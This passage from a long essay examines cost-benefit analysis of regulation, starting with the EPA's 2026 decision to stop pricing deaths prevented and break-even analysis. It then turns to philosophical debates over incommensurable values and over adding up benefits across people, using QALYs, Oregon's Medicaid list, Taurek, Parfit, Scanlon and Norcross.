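Their strongest point is that costs are uncertain too, because engineers find cheaper ways to comply that nobody can predict. The EPA concedes in one short paragraph of its analysis that its cost estimates may be too high, but keeps them anyway. Uncertainty therefore can't explain why the agency stopped putting a dollar value on deaths but still counted the costs.

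Their five points don't address the agency's best argument, its complaint about benefit-per-ton values. A national average can be badly wrong for a handful of turbines. But that is a reason to model where the turbines will stand, or to give a wide range if modelling would cost too much, and not a reason to think the benefit is close to zero.

### Whether later rules still counted deaths

Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, promised in January that the agency would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". A Slate opinion piece, republished by Mother Jones, says the rest of the year proved him wrong. It lists rules in which the agency left out health effects, covering vehicles, coal and oil power plants, wood products and emissions tests for heavy trucks, and says the EPA has extended the practice to other pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide. The EDF (2026), an environmental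 campaign group, adds a rule on tank vessels to the list.

The biggest case came in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026), the agency put no price on the climate damage and didn't properly consider the more than 2,500 early deaths a year that the extra smog and soot are likely to cause.

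The turbine analysis fits these accounts, though they all come from opponents of the repeals. "Considering" is also a vague word, since it could mean only that an official read a paragraph about asthma before signing the rule. A promise to weigh deaths is hard to check when the agency doesn't estimate how many there are. The EPA used to make such estimates even when the results were embarrassing. In Trump's first term, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, it acknowledged that ending Obama's plan for power plants could cause as many as 1,400 premature deaths a year by 2030.

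Outsiders have begun to calculate what regulators left out. By November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* had estimated that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would have a net cost of more than $800 billion over 25 years, whereas the EPA had forecast a saving. It found that the EPA's proposed repeal of the power plant standards could cost about $1.5 trillion more than it saved. Air pollution from the two repeals would add about $780 billion in costs.

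Hubbell's advisory group does the health modelling for this project, so it isn't an independent check on his rebuttal. Still, the first two losses don't depend on the fine-particle estimates that the EPA distrusts. They probably depend a good deal on the price of climate damage, which is harder to pin down. The uncertainty can be wide, as in the EDF's own forecast of between 15,400 and 58,000 deaths from the vehicle repeal by 2055, though even the low figure is large.

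### An unpriced benefit beside a priced cost

For decades, people who objected to pricing lives wanted agencies to stop doing it. When the EPA stopped in January 2026, most of them were appalled. Their reaction was consistent with their objections, because the EPA's change was different from the one they had asked for.

Heinzerling and Ackerman wanted the government to set health standards without weighing them against money, as parts of the Clean Air Act already require. If the law tells an agency to make the air safe, or to demand the best available technology, the agency doesn't need to price a saved life because it isn't weighing lives against costs. But the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on lives while still counting the cost of equipment. Officials then see a rule that costs $50 million and brings "reduced emissions", and when they subtract costs from benefits, the unpriced benefit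 counts as zero. The hospital made the same mistake when it compared ward policies on bed-days alone.

The agency could avoid this by removing the dollars from both sides, or by showing $50 million next to an estimate of 12 deaths and defending its choice in public. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean recommended something like the second course to the Air Force, and it suits people who find pricing repugnant, but it's hard to follow under an order that caps only costs. A low price for a life would do less damage than no price. Even Ford's $200,000 gave the rollover rule some benefit to set against its cost, and an analyst who objected to the figure could replace it with a better one.

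### Break-even analysis

Agencies can also use break-even, or threshold, analysis for benefits they can't price. An analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost, then asks whether it is likely to be that large. The 2003 Circular A-4 recommends this method for effects that nobody can quantify. The hospital used it when it asked whether the families' presence was worth more than 20 bed-days.

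For a rule that saves lives, let *N* be the number of deaths it prevents, *V* the value of preventing one and *C* the cost. Leaving other benefits aside, the rule is worth it if

*N* × *V* ≥ *C*

An analyst who knows *C* can fix either of the other two and solve for the third. The stricter limits in the turbine rule cost $19.4 million up to 2032. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death, they have to prevent about 1.4 deaths to break even. They remove about 1,750 tons of nitrogen oxides over the same years, so preventing one death for every 1,280 tons or so would be enough. The real threshold is probably easier to meet, since the EPA thinks it overestimated these costs and the equipment will keep working after 2032.

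Air pollution scientists can debate whether 1,280 tons is plausible without claiming to know the exact number of deaths. Someone who won't accept $14.2 million can start with the number of deaths prevented instead. If the limits would prevent three deaths, they are worth it for anyone who values preventing a death at $6.5 million or more.

The method works best when the estimates all fall well to one side of the threshold, which here is 1.4 deaths prevented. If experts thought the limits would prevent between 20 and 60 deaths, the rule would pass easily and nobody would need to narrow the range. If they thought between half a death and five, the threshold would fall inside the range, and officials would have to use their judgement. The method is also harder to apply when the benefit can't be counted. An analyst can work out that a rule protecting the view across a national park breaks even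 at $3 a visitor, but somebody still has to decide whether the view is worth $3.

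## Philosophical argument: can different goods share one scale?

An official who asks whether a view is worth $3 a visitor assumes that views and dollars can be measured on one scale. Some philosophers think they can't, and call such goods incommensurable. Others allow that a scale might exist but think officials would do wrong by using it, or would damage the goods they measured. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that anyone who has to choose between such goods is already comparing them and may as well do it openly.

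### Duties that a sum leaves out

Kelman's (1981) article *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, which drew a record number of replies from readers of the magazine *Regulation*, attacked the method on ethical grounds. He took cost-benefit analysis to be a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction overall, and described cases where that view seems to give the wrong answer.

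In one case, two friends are on an Arctic expedition when one of them falls ill. As he dies, he asks the other to come back in ten years and light a candle there. The friend promises and tells nobody. Ten years later, the trip would be a nuisance, and nobody would ever learn that he had broken his word. The costs of going exceed the benefits, so a utilitarian must conclude that going would be wrong. In another case, the police frame an innocent man because punishing someone will deter thieves. Nobody finds out, and the crimes this prevents would have caused more suffering than his imprisonment does.

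Kelman objects that counting the friend's guilt against staying at home can't fix the sum, because the reasoning is circular. The friend has reason to feel guilty only if breaking the promise is wrong, which is what the sum was meant to determine. Counting guilt would also mean that a shameless man may break promises that a decent man has to keep.

Kelman thought that a duty decides what we should do unless it conflicts with another duty, and then we have to deliberate. Costs and benefits are part of that deliberation, since one of our duties is to do good, but they don't settle it.

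In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a collection of the replies, DeLong objected that the language of rights suits yes-or-no questions, while safety comes in degrees. Suppose cleaner air would let one asthmatic stay in town but put 1,000 people out of work, or let 1,000 asthmatics stay but put one person out of work. The same rights are at stake in both cases, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kelman's own theory calls for deliberation here, and people can't deliberate sensibly without the numbers.

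In the same set of replies, the economist Robert Solow wrote that textbooks on the method already let ethical principles override its results. Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, Kelman's colleagues at the commission, added that the method is a guide to collective decisions and was never meant for private ones like the trip to the Arctic.

These replies deal with the candle example well enough, because safety rules mostly change small risks for many people to whom nobody has promised anything. They don't refute the case of the framed man. Those who make them concede that we should rule out some acts before anyone starts counting, which is what Kelman wanted to show. The dispute is then about which regulatory decisions are like framing an innocent man. A factory that knowingly poisons a few neighbors so that everyone else can have cheaper paint seems fairly close to it, but a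 slightly risky road junction doesn't.

### Whether a price lowers a thing's worth

Kelman also thought that pricing a thing could reduce its value, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. Praise is worth little to someone who has paid for it. Kelman tells of a retired economist who complained that he couldn't make friends in his new town, and whose colleague suggested that he buy one. Saying that something is not for sale shows that we value it for its own sake and ends discussion of selling it. Putting a price on it encourages people to keep reconsidering. If somebody asked you every week how much you would take for your vote, you might eventually name a sum.

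Kelman also doubted that the prices measured the right thing. A homeowner usually wants far more money to give up a mountain view than he would pay to obtain one. The price therefore depends on whether he already has a right to the view, which may be what the analysis is supposed to help decide. People may also want their government to hold higher standards than they do. Kelman's examples include people who sometimes act on racial prejudice but support laws against discrimination.

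Solow advised Kelman to read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever he objected to "willingness to pay". If a health service can afford more hospital beds or more preventive treatment, but not both, it is trading lives for lives, and dollars are only a way to keep track. Solow agreed that what people give up in private may be a bad guide to what they want the public to give up, but he called this an error of technique.

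Most of Kelman's examples involve buying and selling, but a government that puts a value on preventing a death isn't selling anything. The Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million doesn't allow anyone to pay that amount to take a life. So the thermometer argument is a prediction about how people's attitudes change when officials write the figure down, and stories about friendship and praise don't test that prediction.

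The argument about the mountain view is better. Solow replied, correctly, that any good economics textbook covers the two prices. But an analyst still can't know which one to use until somebody has decided who owns the view.

### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued more broadly in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that loving children, respecting strangers, admiring paintings and using tools are different ways of valuing things, rather than different amounts of one attitude. In her view, a market price expresses only the kind of value we give to things we use. This affects how we interpret the wage studies behind the value of a statistical life. A woman who takes a dangerous job to feed her children may be doing what she thinks she owes them, so her extra pay would reflect that obligation as well as how much she wants to live.

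In a later essay, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Anderson argued that comparing the overall value of two goods makes sense only if the comparison has some practical use. Ranking every work of art in the world, for example, would be stultifying. If a woman could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she would think about what she owes her mother and her friend, not about which relationship has more value.

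The philosopher Ruth Chang replied that people sometimes need the comparisons Anderson considers pointless. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings has to rank them. The same seems true of the mother and the friend, since a woman who asks what she owes each of them still has to decide which obligation matters more. Chang also denied that two goods must share an ingredient to be comparable.

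Anderson's point about wages is a stronger objection. It gives another reason to distrust wage studies, but by itself it doesn't show that no price could be right.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, made a different argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that part of having that kind of companionship is refusing to treat it as something one can exchange for money.

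Raz believed that someone who chooses money over companionship may have a perfectly good life, but has made himself incapable of companionship. He didn't think companionship was simply worth more than money, which would make choosing the money a mistake.

Chang objected that this makes incommensurability depend on social convention. A simpler difficulty is that the person who throws the stranger out may later take a well-paid job on an oil rig and be away for longer, without thinking any less of the marriage. This suggests that the offer itself is the insult, and that people do sometimes weigh time together against income.

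Raz could answer that his point was the meaning of the offer. But then his argument is mostly about close relationships, such as marriage, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency has no such relationship with the people whose air she regulates. She might still show respect for them by refusing to price their lives, but they might prefer an agency that priced their lives and saved more of them.

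### When every option wrongs someone

In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum separates two questions about a choice. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She accepts that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question, but objects that it provides no way to ask the tragic one and often hides it by making the obvious question look like the only one.

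Suppose two dams each have a net benefit of $10 million, but one of them floods a village whose people refused to leave. An analyst may count all the villagers' losses and still have no line in the table to show that the government wronged them.

Nussbaum thinks facing the tragic question is useful because it makes people ask how they got into such a position. In her writing on India, she describes poor parents who can't send their children to school because they need the children's wages. An adviser who asks only what such a family should do will tell it to pick the less bad option. The state of Kerala instead offered flexible school hours and free lunches, so that fewer families had to choose between schooling and wages.

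An analyst could meet much of this objection by adding a line to the table that records whose rights each option violates. The total would still help answer the obvious question. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a comment on papers from the same conference, the American judge Richard Posner (2000) defends the method on practical grounds and argues that its usefulness doesn't depend on resolving philosophical problems. He may well be right for a single decision. But a government that records only the totals will find it hard to notice that its projects repeatedly flood villages.

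### The small-improvement argument

All these arguments leave open whether one scale could rank the options if people were willing to use it. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that sometimes it couldn't. Chang (2002) sets it out in *The Possibility of Parity* with a choice between two careers. A is a particular career as a lawyer, B is a particular career as a philosopher, and A+ is the same legal career with $1,000 more in pay.

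1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B. The extra $1,000 doesn't settle the matter.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

The careers are therefore incomparable, in the sense that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure each career's value with a single number, because either one number would be larger or the two would be equal.

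The ward policies may work the same way. A manager who can't decide between 100 free bed-days and 80 free bed-days with families at the bedside probably won't find the choice easier if the first policy offers 101.

A natural objection is that one career may really be better and the chooser just can't tell which. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and likes neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but no better than the coffee. She knows how the drinks taste to her, so it's hard to see what relevant fact she could be missing.

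Chang also gives an abstract version, which doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. The legal career is clearly better than the philosopher's if the lawyer's salary is high enough, and clearly worse if it is low enough. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equal at that salary, because then 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

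### Parity or vagueness

Chang believes that options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She calls options incomparable only if none of the four relations holds, so she doesn't think the argument shows that the careers can't be compared.

Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is far more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in one respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable,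 but neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, some other relation must hold between them.

She restricts the claim to cases where people can balance one respect against another. The claim fails under a rule that forbids such balancing. One such rule ranks a situation above another only if nobody is worse off in it and somebody is better off. If your well-being and mine are 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, the rule can't rank them. But if your 9 rises to 10 in the second situation, that situation becomes the better one.

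The line of sculptors looks suspiciously like the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. The paradox arises because "heap" is vague. Chang suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, because things don't come in degrees of comparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defense fails and that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

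John Broome, the philosopher who objected to the compensation test, explains the hard cases by vagueness alone. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Similarly, Broome thinks, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. An extra $1,000 doesn't settle this because it is too little to move the career out of the borderline region.

Broome used what he called the collapsing principle to argue that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Under this principle, if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose there is a range of salaries at which it's plainly false that either career is better. The top of that range can't be sharp to the dollar, so just above it there should be salaries at which it is vague whether the legal career is better. But at those salaries it is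 still false that the philosopher's career is better, so under the principle the legal career is definitely better. This replaces the vague region with a sharp edge, which Broome found implausible, so he concluded that the range of incomparability doesn't exist.

The principle is open to counterexamples. Suppose two flats are identical except that one has an alcove that may or may not count as a room. It is false that the plain flat has more rooms, but it is neither true nor false that the flat with the alcove has more. *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz, also casts doubt on Broome's argument and builds a formal model in which both vagueness and incommensurability can occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par if a rational person may prefer either one.

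Chang's own argument against vagueness is that people may settle a borderline case arbitrarily, but not a hard comparison of values. If Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", they can flip a coin over a man with thinning hair, and they don't really disagree if they sort him differently. But they can't flip a coin to decide whether keeping a certain promise would be morally better than making many people happy. Her contrast is appealing, but perhaps it shows only that the moral question matters more than who counts as bald. It may be vague whether a patient whose organs are failing one by one is already dead, and people shouldn't settle that with a coin toss either.

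### The price a choice implies

Defenders of a single scale can grant that hard cases exist but reply that people have to choose anyway. If an agency rejects a $20 million measure that would prevent two deaths, and nothing else is at stake, it has valued preventing each death at less than $10 million. Kelman considered the same argument about a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion, where adopting the rule implies a value of at least $10 million a life. He answered that the official deliberates and decides without using that figure, which somebody else calculates afterwards.

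He is right about the order of events. A single choice also reveals very little. The agency that turned down the $20 million measure might value preventing a death at $9 million or $2 million, or have no settled value at all. Such choices often involve other considerations too, such as whether the measure might require inspectors to enter people's homes.

The argument is stronger when an agency makes many choices. Kelman's three colleagues pointed out that officials who never balance costs against benefits will probably buy far more safety per dollar in some programs than in others. Tengs and Graham later tried to measure this waste. It can occur even if the officials have no price in mind, so they have reason to compare their decisions with one another.

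### Losses through a series of trades

Another argument for complete rankings is that people without them can lose out through a series of trades, each of which looks acceptable. Suppose a musician can't rank her career against a career in law. Someone offers her a slightly disappointing job as a lawyer, and she takes it, since it isn't worse than music. Then she is offered a place in a slightly worse orchestra than her first, and she takes that too, since it isn't worse than the law job. Finally she pays $1,000 to get her original position back, which leaves her where she started but $1,000 poorer.

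A person with a complete and consistent ranking would have refused at least one of these trades. But the musician could have refused too, because her rankings allowed each of the first two moves without requiring them. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than what she gave up earlier.

Philosophers have proposed several reasons to behave this way. Broome thinks that someone who chooses law over a good job in music has also chosen it over a worse job in music, and should either stick to that decision or disown it. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options that are on a par creates new reasons to stay with it. People also benefit from sticking with a career.

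The drawback of this protection is that two people with the same options may have to choose differently because of what each did last year. That looks odd in a theory of rational choice, but it is normal for a government department, which keeps records and follows precedent. So the argument gives officials a good reason to remember their past decisions, but it doesn't show that they need a single price.

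### Attention and procedure

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, used psychology to defend cost-benefit analysis. In "Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis" (2000), he argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example of it. They also tend to overlook the harm a remedy may cause, and to assume that a technology with large benefits has small risks. A full account of costs and benefits, he argued, shows them facts they would otherwise miss. His more recent essay *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* lists what defenders of the method fear would replace it, including dogma, intuition and the power of interest groups.

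Suppose a baby dies in a plane crash, and regulators propose requiring a separate seat for every infant. Some families who can't afford the extra ticket would drive instead, which is more dangerous. Regulators focused on the crash could easily miss this, but they would catch it if they estimated deaths on the road.

But it would do so without using dollars. Sunstein makes a good argument for measuring both sides of a decision. To justify a single unit, he would also need experiments showing that people handle several columns of figures badly, and that a single total doesn't distract them from whatever has no figure.

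Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, also law professors, conceded more to the critics. In "Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis" (1999), they agreed that overall well-being isn't the only thing that matters morally and that willingness to pay measures it imperfectly. They defended cost-benefit analysis as a procedure for making decisions, not as a theory of what makes a decision right. Officials told only to promote well-being may follow their own preferences, or those of the industry they regulate, without being easily caught. A cost-benefit analysis is cheaper to carry out and easier to check, so it may lead to better results even though it's sometimes wrong.

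This answers Kelman's charge that anyone who uses the method must be a utilitarian. It also means that Adler and Posner need evidence that the procedure works better in practice than the alternatives. Their procedure needs exceptions, for instance when people's preferences rest on false information. To recognize an exception, officials need some view of what matters that doesn't come from the procedure.

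The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepted the principle of weighing costs and benefits but not the usual way of doing it. According to the abstract of *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sen, 2000), the common method is "extraordinarily limited" because it values everything by analogy with a market. Sen wanted a method that could include a wider range of values and more information.

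### Choosing with a range of prices

People who reject a single price can still rank many options. Suppose officials must choose one of three measures, and agree only that preventing a death is worth between $5 million and $20 million and that this value adds up across people.

| Measure | Deaths prevented | Cost | Net benefit at $5 million | Net benefit at $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | $60 million | −$10 million | $140 million |
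| Q | 4 | $10 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| R | 3 | $20 million | −$5 million | $40 million |

Let *V* be the value of preventing one death, in millions of dollars. The net benefit of Q minus that of R is

(4*V* − 10) − (3*V* − 20) = *V* + 10

which is positive at every value in the range. Q prevents more deaths and costs less, so the officials can discard R without settling anything else. For P and Q, the difference is

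(10*V* − 60) − (4*V* − 10) = 6*V* − 50

This is positive only if *V* is above about 8.3, because P costs $50 million more than Q and prevents six more deaths, or about $8.3 million for each extra death prevented. The range includes values above and below that figure, so the officials can't rank P and Q.

The general rule is to rank one option above another only where all admissible weights agree. Suppose there are several goods, and options X and Y provide *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ of good *i*. X ranks above Y if

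Σ *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) > 0

for every admissible set of weights *w*ᵢ. With a single range of prices, as here, it's enough to check the two ends, because the difference changes in a straight line between them. The resulting ranking is incomplete but consistent. If X beats Y at every weight and Y beats Z at every weight, X also beats Z.

Q and R have to be compared using the same price for a death. Q's net benefit runs from $10 million to $70 million and R's from −$5 million to $40 million. These ranges overlap, so someone who compared only the ranges would wrongly conclude that the two measures couldn't be ranked. The overlap comes from pricing a death at $5 million for Q and $20 million for R.

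The rule also reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument. If P became $5 million cheaper, it would be better than before, but it would beat Q only at values above $7.5 million, so the officials still couldn't rank the two. Reproducing the pattern doesn't show which explanation of it is right. Chang denies that ranges can capture her fourth relation, and in *Parity, interval value, and choice* she offers a proof that two items can't be on a par if a range of values represents the worth of each.

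The officials can use Sen's distinction between optimising and maximising to choose between P and Q. Optimising means picking an option that is at least as good as every other, which they can't do here. Maximising, in Sen's sense, means picking one that isn't worse than any other, and both P and Q qualify. The officials may choose either one, or consider what the table leaves out, such as who bears the risk and whether those people agreed to it.

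They do have to check the combined effect of their decisions. Suppose the officials choose P over Q and the next month turn down a separate measure that would prevent seven deaths for $50 million, or about $7.1 million each. The range permits both decisions, since $7.1 million also lies inside it. Together the decisions prevent 10 deaths for $60 million. Choosing Q and accepting the later measure would have prevented 11 deaths for the same money, which is better whatever price they put on preventing a death.

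They can avoid this by applying the rule to whole packages of measures. When decisions come one at a time, they can treat the choice of P as a precedent and accept any later measure that prevents deaths for less than $8.3 million each, unless there is a new objection to it.

The officials still have to agree on the range, and with a very wide one they could rank few of the options. But Q beats R even if the range starts at zero and has no upper limit. If they could agree only that preventing a death is worth at most $8 million, Q would beat P as well.

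## Philosophical argument: may benefits to different people be added up?

The officials who compared P, Q and R agreed that the value of preventing a death adds up across people, so that preventing ten deaths is worth ten times as much as preventing one. Someone can accept a common unit of value and still reject adding it up across people. Health services are useful for studying this disagreement because they already have a unit for health, and many add it up across patients to decide which treatments to buy.

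### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year is one year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. If *w*₁ is the weight for a patient's health in the first year, *w*₂ in the second, and so on until she dies after *T* years, her total is

*Q* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_T

Researchers get the weights from surveys. In one common method, they ask people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in some worse state. If the average answer is six, the weight is 0.6.

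The benefit of a treatment is the difference it makes to this total, and health services compare it with the extra cost:

cost per unit gained = (cost with treatment − cost without) / (*Q* with treatment − *Q* without)

Suppose a patient would live five years at 0.6 on the current treatment and eight years at 0.7 on a new drug. Her totals are 3.0 and 5.6, so the drug adds 2.6 units. If it costs £78,000 more, each unit costs £30,000. (Health services usually also discount future years, which these examples leave out.)

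NICE, the body that decides which new medicines England's National Health Service should pay for, now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per unit, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The government agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to a health minister's answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine should cost less than the lower figure to get a routine recommendation. Between the two figures, committees also consider things like how uncertain the evidence is, and above the higher one they don't regard the medicine as cost-effective. The £30,000 drug, which was at the top of the old range, is in the middle of the new one.

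NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year under its higher threshold. If the budget doesn't grow to match, other patients will lose care. In 2015, economists at the University of York estimated that the health service gains one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for roughly every £13,000 it spends on existing care. If they are right, spending £30,000 from a fixed budget on a drug that adds one QALY deprives other patients of more than two. This counts against the higher threshold only if we may add up small losses to many unknown patients and weigh the total against the gain to a few.

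NICE accepts a higher cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for treatments for the most severe diseases, and up to £300,000 for ultra-rare ones, because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and test. Otherwise, a QALY counts the same whoever gets it, so twenty extra years in full health for one person count as much as one such year for each of twenty people.

### Oregon's draft list

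Suppose £40,000 will pay for either one life-saving operation or 800 minor treatments at £50 each. The operation gives one patient 20 more years in full health, which count as 20 units. Each minor treatment is worth 0.05 units, or about 18 days in full health, so all 800 are worth 40 units. The operation costs £2,000 per unit and the minor treatments cost £1,000 per unit. A health service that ranks treatments by cost per unit will pay for the minor treatments and let the patient who needs the operation die.

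NICE would probably approve both, since they are far below its threshold. The conflict arises when a service can't afford everything, which is what Oregon was planning for. In 1989 its legislature created a commission to rank the treatments that Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, might cover. The state would pay for treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

The commission's draft list of 1990 ranked treatments by cost per unit. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reports that treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked well above treatment for cystic fibrosis, a hereditary disease that damages the lungs and shortens life. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. Capping a tooth cost $38 and improved the patient's health by 0.08 for four years, a gain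 of 0.32 units. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can kill the woman, cost $4,015 and improved her health by 0.71 for 48 years, a gain of about 34 units. Both treatments cost just under $120 a unit, and tooth-capping ranked one place above the surgery. The money for one operation would have paid for capping 105 teeth, for a total gain of about 34 units.

The commission withdrew the draft and tried another method. According to Coffman's history of the list, the commission first ranked broad categories of care, such as maternity care and comfort care, using public input and its own judgement. It then ranked treatments within each category by their effect on health and how well they worked, using cost only to break ties.

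Hadorn blamed the principle behind the draft, which he thought clashed with the "rule of rescue", people's strong sense that they must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Others, including the physician David Eddy, blamed the data, such as the rough cost estimates and single entries that covered very different patients. Better data would have changed some rankings. If a tooth cap had cost $45, for example, it would have ranked below the surgery. But however good the data are, any minor treatment that is cheap enough will rank above an expensive life-saving operation. People who find that unacceptable are objecting to adding up benefits to different people.

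### Taurek and Parfit

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, objected to adding up benefits to different people even when each stands to lose the same thing. He imagined having a supply of a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

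Taurek asks us to suppose that David owns the drug. David may surely keep it, and if the five tell him that their deaths would be a worse thing than his, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only as much as he would. Taurek thought that we would rescue five valuable objects from a fire before one because objects matter for the value we see in them. He thought a person's death matters chiefly because of what that person loses, and four more deaths don't make any one person's loss greater. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

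Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may save himself because the life is his own. A stranger who owned the drug would lose nothing either way, so he couldn't give that reason. Taurek believed that a person needn't bear a minor pain to spare a stranger agony. If outsiders had the same permission, they could relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony, which Parfit found absurd.

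Parfit also saw nothing mysterious in a sum of suffering. A person who would rather have one migraine than fifty headaches has compared a sum of pains with a single pain. Fifty people with one such headache each suffer about as much in total as one person who has all fifty, although nobody feels all of it. He denied that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

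This shows that the sum makes sense, but not that it should decide what we do. The person who puts up with fifty headaches also escapes the migraine. But if one person gets a migraine so that fifty others can escape their headaches, nothing makes up for his pain. Parfit allowed for this worry when he suggested that someone could believe we should prevent one great harm even when many small ones would together be a worse outcome.

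Another argument against flipping a coin applies when the harms are equal. Suppose the six people don't yet know which of them will need the whole supply. If the owner flips a coin, each has a 50% chance of surviving. If the owner saves the five, each has a five-in-six chance, so all six would choose that rule. David might later object, as Broome did about pricing risks, that they agreed only because they didn't know who would lose. But the rule improved David's chances too, so he can hardly say it ignored him.

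### Scanlon's tie-breaker

T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding anything up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people's objections should be considered one at a time. At first this seems to support flipping the coin again, because David and each of the five have the same objection to dying.

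Scanlon's solution begins with a rescuer who must choose between two sides, with one person on each. Their claims balance, so she may flip a coin. If a second person joins one side and she still flips a coin, she does exactly what she would have done if he had not been there. He can object that she gave his life no weight, and the only way to give it weight is to let it break the tie.

Taurek could answer that the coin does give the newcomer something, a 50% chance of living. The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised another problem, which is that the newcomer's claim tips the balance only when combined with the claim of the person next to him. That looks a lot like adding.

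The tie-breaking argument also applies only when the individual harms on each side are equal. If David would lose his life and a million others would each lose both legs, comparing people one at a time favors David, whose loss is greater. Scanlon was willing to let somewhat smaller harms count together against a larger one, but a tie-breaker alone does not justify that.

### Headaches against a life

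Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defended adding up harms to different people even where doing so seems least attractive. He argued that a large enough number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death.

His argument is a chain of smaller comparisons. One death is less bad than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. He assumes that "better than" is transitive: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. On that assumption, one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches. Anyone who thinks these jumps are too large can add steps in between, such as broken ankles and sprains.

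One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject a step in the chain, most plausibly the top one, and hold that a single death is worse than any number of lesser injuries. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

The other way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can send it down one of three tracks, where it will cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. Suppose the death is less bad than the broken legs, and the broken legs are less bad than the headaches. If the headaches are also less bad than the death, then whichever track the driver picks, another would have been less bad.

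Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reached the same conclusion by considering risk. It is better that one person die than that five million people each face a one in a million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. It is also better for five million people to face that risk than for each of them to have a headache for a day. So it is better that one person die than that five million people each have a headache for a day.

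A critic can object to how Norcross joins these steps, because people who take a tiny risk to get rid of their own headaches make a sensible choice, whereas the one person who dies gets nothing in return. But that objection is about who bears the harm, so it doesn't show that the headaches add up to less. Most governments also accept some deaths for small benefits to many people, as Norcross points out about speed limits.

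### Adding up only comparable claims

Many people want a middle position. They would save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches, but if enough people faced paralysis, they would prevent that rather than save one life. Frances Kamm, who did much to develop this position, imagines that we can save only one of two strangers, and that saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide which stranger lives.

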